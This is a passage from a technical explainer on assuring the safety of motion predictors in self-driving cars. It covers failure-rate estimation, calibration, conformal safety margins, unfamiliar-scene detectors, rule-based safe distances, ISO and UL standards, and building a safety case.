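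Adaptive stress testing needed much less computation per collision, but its collisions tended to follow a single pattern, a problem known as mode collapse. They also required position errors that were far less likely than those DiFS found. DiFS's collisions were more varied, and Warner and colleagues checked whether the truck could still have stopped in each of the nine it caused. In four, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. The other five were planner failures, which engineers can fix by changing the planner.

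This planner follows a hierarchy of rules, and the program interfered with its perception, so the experiment does not show how well a learned predictor would perform. To test one, the program could instead control the other driver's acceleration and braking, as Koren's program did with pedestrians. The credibility of the failures it found would depend on how realistically the simulated driver behaved.

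### Turning found failures into a failure rate

Importance sampling corrects for testing hard cases more often than they occur. Let p(x) be how often scene x occurs on the road and q(x) how often it occurs in the test. Let fail(x) be 1 if the system fails in that scene and 0 otherwise. The real failure rate is the sum over all scenes

Σ p(x) × fail(x)

Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, so this equals

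Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × fail(x)

The second sum is the average of p(x)/q(x) × fail(x) over scenes drawn at the test frequencies q. Engineers can therefore estimate it by drawing N scenes from q, giving each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), adding up the weights and dividing by N. A failure in a scene that the test contains 500 times too often counts for 1/500 of a failure.

Suppose one driveway encounter in 1,000 is a "creep and stop", in which the other car edges out and halts at the edge of the lane. If the predictor fails in 10% of these and never in other encounters, its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A random test of 1,000 encounters then has about a 90% chance of containing no failures.

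Engineers instead run 1,000 encounters, half of them creep-and-stops, with the details of each kind varying as they do on the road. Each creep-and-stop has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the predictor fails in 50 of them, the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. The 95% margin of error is about 27% of the estimate. Random testing would need more than 500,000 encounters to be equally precise.

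But the weight of 0.002 depends on knowing that creep-and-stops make up one encounter in 1,000. If nobody has measured this, the same 50 failures are compatible with very different rates:

| Real share of creep-and-stops | Weight of each failure | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 1 in 100,000 |

More simulation reduces only the 27% margin. To reduce the hundredfold uncertainty about the share of driveway encounters that are creep-and-stops, engineers can use fleet recordings. If they find 100 creep-and-stops in 100,000 recorded driveway encounters, the real share is probably between 0.08% and 0.12%. If they find none, the share is at most about 3 in 100,000, and creep-and-stops add at most about 3 failures per million encounters.

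This works for events that engineers can recognise and count in recordings. It is much harder for the altered paths in Zhang's experiment, because nobody knows how often a car wobbles in a particular way. Engineers therefore cannot convert the 62% of attacks that moved the forecast by half a lane into a failure rate on the road.

The example also assumed that ordinary encounters never cause a failure, which the test barely checks because it includes only about 500 of them. Each has a weight of almost 2, so a single failure among them would raise the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. Corso and colleagues point out that large weights like these are a sign that the test frequencies fit the problem badly.

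Scenes that engineers never draw for the test cause a different error. The formula is valid only if every scene in which the system can fail has some chance of being drawn. If engineers base the test frequencies on a search with mode collapse, they may test one kind of failure thoroughly and almost never draw the others. The estimate will then usually be too low, and its margin of error will look misleadingly small.

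Newer methods try to combine searching for failures with estimating how often they occur. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues developed a simulation method that does both at once. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends finding the likely failure region, concentrating tests there and then certifying the failure probability with importance sampling. Both approaches still need a realistic model of how often each situation occurs.

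### What a scenario catalogue can claim

Many developers test their systems on a catalogue of scenarios, each with a range of values for speed, distance and timing. A good catalogue supports the claim that the system passed the listed scenarios at values no further apart than a stated interval. Corso and colleagues describe ways to measure this coverage, such as the size of the largest untested gap in the scenario space. The tests can still miss a failure that occurs only in a region smaller than that gap.

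Testing closely spaced values soon takes too many runs as the number of quantities grows. If testers try every combination of ten values for each quantity, a merge described by six quantities takes a million runs, and one described by ten takes ten billion.

More fundamentally, coverage refers only to the quantities somebody thought to include. Suppose a catalogue describes the vehicle ahead by its length, speed and distance. Testers could cover every combination without simulating the backwards-facing pickup in Phoenix, because the catalogue has no entry for the angle between a tow truck and its load. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, calls such cases unknown scenarios.

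Examining a catalogue's entries cannot show that it is complete, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from ordinary driving. Engineers can draw 3,000 encounters at random from the fleet's recordings and check whether each fits an entry. If all of them do, at most about 0.1% of encounters fall outside the catalogue. At 20 encounters per mile, that could still mean one uncatalogued encounter every 50 miles.

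### Do falling discovery rates show that the list is nearly complete?

A developer could reply that proof is unnecessary. If engineers keep looking and find fewer and fewer new types of failure, that is measurable evidence that few remain.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a type not seen before. This chance is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose engineers collect mispredictions from ordinary driving and sort them by type. If 40 types have appeared exactly once after 500 mispredictions, about 8% of further mispredictions will be of a new type. If only 12 types have appeared exactly once after 1,000, the share falls to 1.2%. In a fleet with 400 mispredictions a week, the engineers should then expect about five a week of a type they have never seen.

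The estimate is valid only if the mispredictions come from ordinary driving. A search program can stop finding new types of misprediction because it keeps repeating one it has already found, as in mode collapse. Corso and colleagues describe a rule that stops testing when further runs hardly increase coverage. This rule has the same weakness, because coverage can also stop growing when the search is stuck.

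Engineers also need to define the types before they count. If "misjudged a turning vehicle" is a single type, they will soon stop finding new types, even if the predictor misjudges buses, trailers and motorcycles for three different reasons. They have to restart the count when the software or the city changes.

Even a correct estimate measures only how common new types are, not how dangerous they are. If the unseen types make up 1.2% of mispredictions and one in ten of them causes a crash, they alone would cause 1.2 crashes per 1,000 mispredictions, which exceeds the failure budget of one. Developers therefore have to record how close each newly found type came to causing harm, as well as how many new types they find.

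## Uncertainty estimates and safeguards while driving

Self-driving cars will meet situations that engineers did not find before release, however long they searched. A wrong forecast does less harm in these situations if the predictor reports high uncertainty. For example, the planner can still prepare for both futures if the predictor assigns a 60% probability to the wrong one and 40% to the right one, but it may discard the right one if the wrong one is assigned 99%. The Zoox crash in Las Vegas followed a wrong forecast made with high confidence. Developers can reduce this danger by checking the predicted probabilities, adding margins around forecasts, detecting unfamiliar scenes and adding safeguards that don't depend on the forecast.

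### Measuring calibration

A predictor is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) gives the example that about 80% of the events assigned a probability of 80% should happen. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the usual check, which is to sort forecasts into bins by their stated probability and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of events that happened. The expected calibration error is the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

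Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, did this for a predictor in simulated towns that it had not seen in training. The predictor used detections from the car and from roadside sensors. For each of 5,962 frames, they drew 15 possible paths for the car, each lasting four seconds at constant speed. They calculated each path's collision risk from the predictor's forecasts, then checked whether the car would have hit other road users on that path, given how they actually moved.

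| Stated collision risk | Share of paths that hit a road user |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9% |
| 35% | 24% |
| 65% | 46% |
| 75% | 57% |

In the middle of the range, the stated risk is too high, which makes the car more cautious than necessary. The errors in the first row are the dangerous ones, because a stated risk of zero does not steer the planner away from a path. With the car's own sensors alone, 7.1% of those paths hit someone.

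Better forecasts would not prevent all of these collisions. When Li and colleagues replaced the forecasts with the true future motion of every detected road user, 1.8% of the zero-risk paths still ended in a collision, probably because the sensors had missed some road users or located them incorrectly. Calibrating the forecasts cannot help with a pedestrian the system has not detected.

The probabilities of the individual modes looked much better, with an expected calibration error of at most 1.3 percentage points. But this measure is insensitive to rare events. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 0.1% to a cyclist turning across the car's path, and cyclists in that position turn 1% of the time. The gap is only 0.9 percentage points, but the turn is ten times as likely as predicted.

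A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. If 30% of drivers waiting in driveways pull out, a predictor that assigns each of them a 30% chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated, but the planner cannot use its forecasts to distinguish the drivers who will pull out from those who won't.

Engineers can often repair poor calibration without retraining the network by learning a correction from separate recordings. In the example above, the correction would turn a stated 35% into about 24%. The correction becomes less reliable the more the roads where the car drives differ from those recordings. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) finds that motion prediction researchers have studied calibration far less than how to produce uncertainty estimates.

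### Uncertain drivers and uncertain networks

A forecast can be uncertain because another driver may do either of two things, or because the network was trained on too few similar scenes. More training data reduces only the second kind of uncertainty.

Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, estimate the two separately. One of their methods trains several copies of a network on the same data from different random starting points. Each copy predicts a range of accelerations and turning rates, which a model of vehicle motion converts into a range of positions. The total uncertainty is

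average spread within each copy + spread between the copies' average forecasts

where the first term represents variation in driving and the second represents the network's lack of knowledge.

The second term can be small when it should be large, because all the copies learn from the same recordings. If those recordings contain no backwards-facing pickup on a tow truck, the copies may all make the same wrong forecast. Chugh and Dorn note that such estimates do not guarantee that the predicted region contains the real position as often as stated, so they correct the region's size with a method called conformal prediction.

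### A safety margin from past errors

Conformal prediction turns a predictor's past errors into a margin. It requires no knowledge of how the network works or how its errors are distributed. For cars in driveways, the steps would be:

1. Collect n past encounters that played no part in training the predictor.
2. For each one, record how much further into the road the other car came than the predictor forecast.
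3. Choose a, the share of new encounters in which the margin may turn out too small.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one ranked (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.
5. Add that error to every new forecast as a safety margin.

With 999 errors and a = 0.01, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99, so the margin is the 990th smallest error. Suppose that error is 1.6 metres. If the forecast puts the bumper half a metre short of the lane, the planner must allow for the bumper being up to 1.1 metres inside the lane. The dangerous 1.5-metre error in the driveway example would have fallen within this margin.

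The margin is guaranteed to be large enough in at least 99% of new encounters, provided they are of the same kind as the old ones. When a new error is sorted together with the 999 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990.

This reasoning also works for a bad predictor, but the margin may then be too large to use. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, applied the method to almost 50,000 recorded paths from nuScenes, using a predictor that assumed constant speed and heading. The 90% margin for a vehicle's position after six seconds was a circle with a radius of 24 metres. It contained the real position 90.1% of the time, but a planner that avoided such circles could hardly move in a city.

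### When new encounters differ from old ones

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that nobody could tell from the errors alone which encounter was new. As in the failure counts, forecasts from the same drive are not separate cases.

In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) therefore treat a whole drive as one case and use its largest error. They also calibrate the clearance of the path that the planner selects, rather than the forecast. This is sensible because a planner that looks for the clearest path will tend to pick paths for which the forecast is too optimistic, so a margin based on average forecasts could be too small for the selected path.

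They tested the method on 300 drives from nuPlan, allowing the stated clearance to be wrong in 10% of drives. To obtain this guarantee, they had to subtract 1.43 metres from the clearance when they calculated it from a single predicted future, but only 0.03 metres when they averaged over the worst of many predicted futures. The second version let them certify in 87.3% of drives that the path would not touch anyone, compared with 68.7% for the first. The stated clearance held in 93.3% to 96.7% of test drives, depending on the version.

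The guarantee applies only if the company keeps the planner it used for calibration, because a new planner can change how other drivers behave. If the planner changes, engineers have to calibrate again, preferably on drives with the new one.

### A guarantee that holds only on average

Suppose 95% of encounters involve a road user going straight and 5% involve one who turns. If a margin is large enough in 99.5% of the straight encounters but only 89.5% of the turns, it is large enough in 0.95 × 99.5% + 0.05 × 89.5% = 99% of all encounters. The guarantee therefore holds, even though about one in ten turning road users goes beyond the margin.

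Long and colleagues tested an extreme case by calibrating the margin only on vehicles going straight, then applying it to vehicles that turned. The 90% margin covered just 66.9% of the turning vehicles. Moving from Boston to Singapore, by contrast, barely changed the errors. These figures don't apply directly to a learned predictor, which would anticipate more of the turns and might be more sensitive to the change of city.

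One remedy is to calibrate uncertainty estimates separately for each kind of scene. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) does this for four driving scenarios, since errors tend to be smaller when vehicles move smoothly and predictably. But engineers cannot keep dividing scenes until every input has its own guarantee. According to *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), that is impossible with finite data unless one makes further assumptions.

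The guarantee also holds only on average across the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. Long and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 cases and calculated a 90% margin from each draw. Only 55% of these margins covered at least 90% of the remaining cases. Increasing the margin's radius slightly, from 24 to about 26 metres, raised that share to nearly 100%, so this problem is easy to fix.

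### A million cases for one in a million

The required rank, (n + 1)(1 − a), cannot exceed the number of cases n, so the method needs at least 1/a − 1 cases. That is 99 cases for a = 0.01 and 999,999 for a = one in a million. With exactly that many cases, the margin is the largest error among them. With fewer, the formula gives an infinite margin.

As with the zero-failure bound, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/a. At the 20 encounters per mile assumed earlier, a million encounters take 50,000 miles, which Waymo's fleet drives in about two hours. But setting a margin for a particular kind of encounter takes a million encounters of that kind. If creep-and-stops make up one encounter in 1,000, collecting a million of them takes 50 million miles, or about three months of the fleet's driving.

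Even then, the result may be of little use. The largest error in a million encounters could come from a driver who fell asleep or a car that another vehicle pushed into the road. A car whose planner left enough room for an error that large at every driveway might be unable to drive down the street.

### Why learned models fail for very rare behaviour

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, argue that all learned models of human driving have this problem. Suppose a car plans ten seconds ahead and each plan has a 0.001 probability of a safety violation. The car would then have a violation about every three hours. They estimate that human drivers achieve a probability below 10⁻⁷ and conclude that automated cars need about 10⁻⁸. They then list the smallest probability they could find in published work for each type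 of model:

| Model of other people's motion | Smallest violation probability used |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.001 |
| Vehicle dynamics with Gaussian noise | 0.001 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.05 |
| Driver who acts almost optimally, with random errors | 0.01 |
| Hidden Markov model of intentions | 0.01 |
| Quantile regression, which learns the bounds directly | 0.05 |
| Scenario optimization, which sets bounds from past cases | 0.01 |
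| Generative models | No explicit guarantee |

Researchers had chosen these levels, so they don't show where the models fail. To find that out, Cheng and colleagues tested the models on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They made the test very easy by telling the models which lane each driver would end up in, testing only situations with close matches in the training data, and counting only errors in the first two seconds.

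Gaussian models, which assume that deviations follow a bell curve, were reasonably accurate down to a probability of about 0.01. At lower probabilities they were often wrong by orders of magnitude, because real drivers make sudden large movements more often than a bell curve allows. Combining up to four bell curves did not help. The bounds also became impractical, because a region meant to contain all but about one in ten million paths extended into the neighbouring lanes, leaving no room for anyone to drive alongside.

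Quantile regression avoids assuming a bell curve by learning directly where to draw the boundary. But it needs examples outside the boundary, and there are almost none when the probability of falling outside is tiny. Cheng and colleagues found that the smallest probability it could estimate accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data. Extending that trend to a probability of 10⁻⁸ gave a requirement of trillions of kilometres of driving data. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018.

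The target of 10⁻⁸ is stricter than necessary for a predictor, though. For a car averaging 25 mph, it means one violation in about seven million miles. That is a reasonable target for crashes, but a road user can leave the predicted region without hitting anything. If one in 1,000 of these errors causes a crash, as in the failure budget, a target of 10⁻⁵ is enough, and the estimate falls from trillions of kilometres to billions. A fleet can also record many road users per kilometre, which could reduce the distance further. Even the estimate's order of magnitude is uncertain, because the projection extends far beyond the data.

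These objections cast doubt on the exact number more than on the argument. A probability of 10⁻⁵ is still a thousand times smaller than the level at which the Gaussian models broke down. Recent work has not moved towards such low levels. Chang and Ahmed use 10%, as do Long and colleagues. Li and colleagues' safeguard accepts paths with a stated collision risk of up to 30%, which corresponds to a real risk of about 20%. The safeguard reconsiders the path every fifth of a second, so this risk is not its crash rate, but accepting such paths is still very far from a guarantee at 10⁻⁵.

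Cheng and colleagues propose relying on rules that people can be expected to follow, for example that a driver who appears to yield to a merging car will not then speed up and hit it. Engineers would no longer have to learn from data how likely drivers are to break such a rule, but the car would be unprotected against a driver who did.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

A car could also drive more cautiously whenever a scene differs too much from the training data. Some detectors identify such scenes by monitoring the predictor's recent errors. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) describes one that keeps a running score. At each step, the score rises if the latest error is more typical of unfamiliar scenes than of familiar ones, and falls otherwise, but never below zero. The detector raises an alarm when the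 score passes a threshold. Because errors are normally larger at a busy junction than on a motorway, it uses separate thresholds for periods of low and high error.

Guo and Su tested their detector with two predictors on three datasets. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The detector reached 0.93 and 0.95, compared with 0.87 and 0.89 for a version with a single threshold. It raised the alarm after 8.2 steps on average when it was given full information about what errors in unfamiliar scenes look like, and after 12.4 steps when it was given none. These delays are about one second if a step lasts a tenth of a second, but four to six seconds if it lasts half a second, as in the nuScenes annotations.

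When unfamiliar scenes are rare, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still raise mostly false alarms. Guo and Su also report average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different thresholds. It was only 0.11 for one predictor and 0.20 for the other, so most alarms were false. The false-alarm rate was about 0.035, which by their definition means one false alarm every 29 steps. In separate simulated sequences, the detector went 2,000 to 3,000 steps between false alarms, which is still one every four to 25 minutes, depending on the length of a step.

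The unfamiliar scenes were also artificial. Guo and Su created them by slightly altering road users' past paths, much as Zhang and colleagues did in their attacks. The alterations had an exact starting time from which to measure the delay, but tests on them do not show whether the detector would notice a strange vehicle or an unusual junction.

A detector that relies on past errors also cannot raise an alarm until some forecasts have proved wrong. That may be soon enough when a car enters a snowstorm, but it is too late when another driver creeps out of a driveway and stops, because the first serious error may cause a crash.

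Other detectors, which compare the scene with the training data before the outcome is known, did much worse in the same tests. One that modelled the network's internal representation of familiar scenes had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81, and another was close to chance.

Shao and colleagues tried using uncertainty to identify individual wrong forecasts. They trained five networks to predict whether a road user would go straight, turn left, turn right or stop. Wrong predictions generally had higher uncertainty than correct ones, and a low probability for the most likely manoeuvre was among the best warning signs. Disagreement between the networks increased at unfamiliar intersections but did not identify wrong predictions well enough by itself. Shao and colleagues call the approach promising but advise caution, which fits the evidence.

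### Physical limits and safe distances

Some safeguards ask where another road user could go instead of where they will probably go. The set of all positions that someone could physically reach within a given time is called a reachable set. For a car moving at speed v that can accelerate at up to a, the furthest point straight ahead after t seconds is

vt + ½at²

and a car that stays out of every reachable set until it has stopped cannot hit anyone, if the limits are right. The calculation needs no forecast of intentions. The woman in Tempe, for example, was within walking distance of the car's path however often Uber's software changed her classification.

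But reachable sets grow quickly. In the driveway example, the other car's bumper is half a metre short of the lane and 1.25 metres from the side of the ego vehicle's path. Accelerating from a standstill at 3 m/s², the car can reach that path in 0.9 seconds. If the ego vehicle is five metres away when the car starts moving, and travelling at 40 km/h, it needs almost nine metres to stop, even with instant braking at 7 m/s². It would have to travel about 11 metres to get clear, but it covers only ten in 0.9 seconds. A planner that allowed for every physically possible movement would therefore have to slow down sharply at every driveway where a car was waiting.

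*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also describes how safeguards based on the worst case make the car overly conservative. Its alternative uses a probabilistic model of pedestrians, which allows more normal driving but gives a weaker guarantee.

Rule-based safe distances reduce the problem by assuming some reasonable behaviour. The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack*, describe it as deriving weak requirements from vehicle physics and the limits of visibility. A simple rule for following another car shows how the reasoning works. If both cars travel at speed v, the car ahead can brake at up to b₁, and the ego vehicle reacts after r seconds and then brakes at b₂, the gap must be at least

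vr + v²/(2b₂) − v²/(2b₁)

which is the ego vehicle's stopping distance minus that of the car ahead. This form applies when the ego vehicle brakes no harder than the car ahead. At 90 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second, the result depends heavily on the assumed braking:

| Car ahead brakes at | Ego vehicle brakes at | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 13 m |
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 26 m |
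| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s², as on a wet road | 52 m |

None of these gaps is enough if the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, a case the rule excludes by assumption. A similar rule for driveways could assume that a waiting driver will give way. The ego vehicle could then drive at normal speed, but the rule would offer no protection if the driver pulled out.

Safeguards of this kind also depend on perception. Chang and Ahmed point out that methods that keep a car within a mathematically defined safe set give strong guarantees, but only for the assumed vehicle motion and the surroundings as the system represents them. If the system doesn't detect a cyclist, it computes no reachable set for that cyclist, and the guarantees don't cover a collision with them. Separate perception, as in Zoox's collision checker, would help catch such misses.

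The main advantage of these safeguards, as with BMW's redundant sensors, is that they can fail for different reasons than the network does. However, bad weather or a missed detection can still cause the safeguards and the network to fail together.

### The price in needless braking

A safeguard that reacts to possible danger will also react when nothing happens. Li and colleagues tested a hand-written rule that braked for pedestrians and cyclists on the assumption that they would keep their current speed and direction. In two runs of 53 simulated scenarios using the car's own detections, the rule reduced the number of scenarios in which the car was at fault from 8 and 7 to 4 and 3. But it also slowed the car in control scenarios, raising the average route time from 30.7 to 33.3 seconds, or about 8%.

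The safeguard in *CoSel* uses learned forecasts and replaces the planner's path when the stated risk exceeds a set budget. Li and colleagues replayed recorded simulations to see how different budgets would have worked:

| Risk budget | Collisions flagged in advance, of 11 | Median warning | Steps flagged in scenarios without a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 5.9 s | 11.4% |
| 30% | 9 | 2.3 s | 5.4% |
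| 50% | 8 | 1.9 s | 3.3% |

The strictest budget caught every collision and gave the longest warning, but it would have interfered for about seven seconds of every minute in scenarios with nothing to avoid. No setting was obviously best, and Li and colleagues chose 30%. With that budget, their system had 31 collisions with other road users on 85 test routes. The safeguard had reacted within the last three seconds before 27 of them. Some of these were collisions from behind, which braking cannot prevent and may cause.

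An earlier version of the safeguard was overcautious and performed badly. It vetoed every option that a learned model predicted was likely to cause a collision, which removed options at 49% of the steps. On the first six routes, average route completion fell from 93.6% to 74.5%, and the researchers stopped the test.

False alarms can also lead developers to weaken a safeguard, as Uber did when it added a one-second delay before braking. Developers should therefore measure needless braking as carefully as missed dangers, on ordinary drives and with the settings the cars will use.

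Engineers also need to measure how often a safeguard's assumptions hold. If it assumes that waiting drivers will give way, engineers can count how often drivers in the fleet's recordings fail to do so at each speed and distance. This is much easier than predicting what a particular driver will do, but showing that fewer than one in 100,000 fails to give way still takes about 300,000 encounters with no failures.

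## Building a safety argument for a predictor

Test scores, failure counts and safeguards each support a different claim, and none shows by itself that a car is acceptably safe. A safety case connects them by starting with a claim about the whole vehicle, dividing it into smaller claims and giving evidence for each. Developers can draw on five standards, but none specifies how good a predictor has to be.

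### Five standards without a pass mark

| Standard | Current edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Hazards that arise without a fault |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, 2024 | AI in road vehicles, including machine-learned parts |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Automated driving systems as a whole |
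| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | The safety case for autonomous vehicles |

ISO is revising ISO 26262. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, the first part of the new edition was still a working draft in March 2026.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest, or "QM", which requires only ordinary quality management. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a table in which a frequent and potentially fatal hazard gets a B if a driver can easily control it and a D if it is difficult or impossible to control. Removing the driver therefore moves many hazards towards D.

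The level determines how rigorously engineers must guard against faults such as a broken wire or a programming error. A predictor can be free of such faults and still be wrong about the car in the driveway. Werling and colleagues note that ISO 26262 takes the intended behaviour as given. If nobody has specified that the car should slow down for potholes, the analysis will not cover potholes. They add that the standard calls for engineers to resolve every error they find, which is impossible for parts that will always make some errors. They are referring to perception, but the same is true of prediction.

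ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers reduce the risk in the known hazardous scenarios and search for the unknown ones. They also choose an acceptance criterion, such as being at least as safe as a competent human driver. They then turn this criterion into a measurable target for each class of scenario, as Abbaspour and colleagues describe.

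A part with the lowest rating under ISO 26262, QM, can still be hazardous under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a driver-assistance feature that lets people take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. They rated its unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible. But if perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go just when the car needs steering. When Abbaspour and colleagues analysed this case under ISO 21448, they found that it could cause severe injuries and required further risk assessment.

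ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. ISO explains in the introduction that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI has too many uses in vehicles and changes too quickly, so each project has to make its own argument. Hazard analysis is outside the document's scope.

ISO/TS 5083 brings these documents together for complete automated driving systems, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to those systems. UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, covers how to build and evaluate the safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision, according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated vehicles and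 uses UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 to fill the gap.

A developer can follow all five and still have to decide, and defend, how often the predictor may be wrong.

### From missed stop signs to a test score

The best public illustration of how to make such a decision concerns perception. For BSI, the UK's national standards body, Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, worked through the example of a camera system that detects stop signs:

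1. A safety analysis of the vehicle sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles.
2. Engineers divide this by the number of signs the car will meet, which gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign.
3. The camera records each sign in many frames. Engineers decide how many correct detections the car needs and, from its top speed and worst-case braking, how far from the sign it needs them.
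4. The resulting requirement is that the network must detect stop signs on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections and allow a position error of up to 1.2 metres.
5. Engineers translate all three into a score they can test, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines missed signs, false detections and errors in location. The network must reach it across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

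Hawkins does not give the permissible number in step 1 or the calculation that leads from it to 95%. Omitting them is understandable in a teaching example, but they are the hardest part.

The 95% also doesn't determine how many signs the car will miss. At 30 mph and ten frames a second, the car records about 60 frames over the last 80 metres before a sign. If the network misses three random frames for every sign, the car can still stop easily. If it misses one sign in 20 in every frame and detects all the others, it scores the same 95%, but the car fails to stop at one sign in 20.

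A demand for complete coverage quickly becomes hard to meet. Hawkins asks for examples of each viable combination of conditions, and the listed levels of weather, light, obstruction and damage give 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images, an average of 30 per combination, spread over 43 types of sign. Engineers therefore add synthetic rain, fog and glare. The images also come from Germany, while the car is meant for UK roads. The example removes the signs that don't exist in the UK, but this doesn't add the UK signs that are missing.

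For the final test, people who did not develop the network assemble a separate dataset with extra images of difficult conditions. The chosen network scores above 0.90 up to a certain density of artificial haze. If that density is too low, engineers can return to the vehicle level and restrict the car to thinner fog. Because of the extra difficult images, the score does not estimate performance in ordinary driving.

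### A requirement for crossing traffic

Engineers can derive a requirement for a predictor in the same way. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, and another car is about to cross its path. The self-driving car brakes at 5 m/s², which is firm but below its limit, after a delay of half a second for computing and for the brakes to respond. The distance it needs to stop is

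17.9 × 0.5 + 17.9²/(2 × 5) = 9 + 32 = 41 metres

so the planner must take the crossing into account at least 41 metres before the conflict point, where the two paths meet. The distance depends strongly on the conditions:

| Speed | Braking | Distance before the conflict point | Time to reach it at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 5 m/s² | 18 m | 1.6 s |
| 40 mph | 5 m/s² | 41 m | 2.3 s |
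| 40 mph | 3 m/s², as on a slippery road | 62 m | 3.5 s |

An eight-second forecast is long enough in every row. What matters is whether the crossing appears in it early enough and with enough probability for the planner to act. Using the earlier definition of a prediction failure and the illustrative budget of one failure in 200,000 encounters, a first version of the requirement could be:

*Whenever another road user enters the ego vehicle's path and would meet it there, at least one mode with a probability of 5% or more must include this from 41 metres before the conflict point onwards. The predictor may fail to do so in at most one in 200,000 relevant encounters.*

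No predictor could meet this requirement at driveways. Suppose one in 1,000 waiting drivers pulls out in front of the car without any earlier sign. A perfectly calibrated predictor gives each of them a 0.1% chance of pulling out, which is below the 5% threshold. It therefore fails in one encounter in 1,000, which is 200 times the permitted rate. Engineers could lower the threshold, but then the car would brake for almost every waiting driver. They could also assign this part of the risk to the planner, which might slow the car or move it over when it passes an occupied driveway. Finding this problem by calculation costs much less than finding it after training and testing the network.

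The predictor's stated confidence must also be reliable. The Zoox crash involved a confident forecast of an entry that never happened, so at least 95% of the entries that the predictor calls at least 95% likely should occur. There also needs to be a limit on how much closer other road users come to the car than predicted. For a car with 75 centimetres of lane on each side, engineers might set that limit at 50 centimetres.

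Perception needs a matching requirement. If the predictor needs one second of observed motion, the system must detect the other car 59 metres before the conflict point. With the five seconds of history used in Argoverse 2, the distance would be 130 metres. If a hedge hides a side road until the self-driving car is 30 metres away, no predictor can give enough warning at 40 mph. Even if the forecast is correct from the first moment, the car has to approach at 34 mph or less.

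### The argument from top claim to evidence

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation, the most widely used format, the claims are called goals, the reasoning that divides them is called a strategy and the evidence at the bottom is called a solution. For the predictor, the top claim might be that the self-driving system poses no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain. One claim below it would be that wrong predictions cause at most one injury crash per 10 million miles. That claim needs support from several kinds of evidence:

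| Part | Claim | Evidence | What a case study can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The limits on prediction failures are strict enough | Hazard analysis, stopping distances, a calculation from failures to crashes | A hazard nobody had considered |
| Data | The recordings represent the roads where the car will drive | Counts by place, weather and type of road user, and checks of the labels | An example of a labelling error |
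| Test results | At most one encounter in 200,000 fails | All failures in a random sample that developers did not use for training or tuning | An illustration of what counts as a failure |
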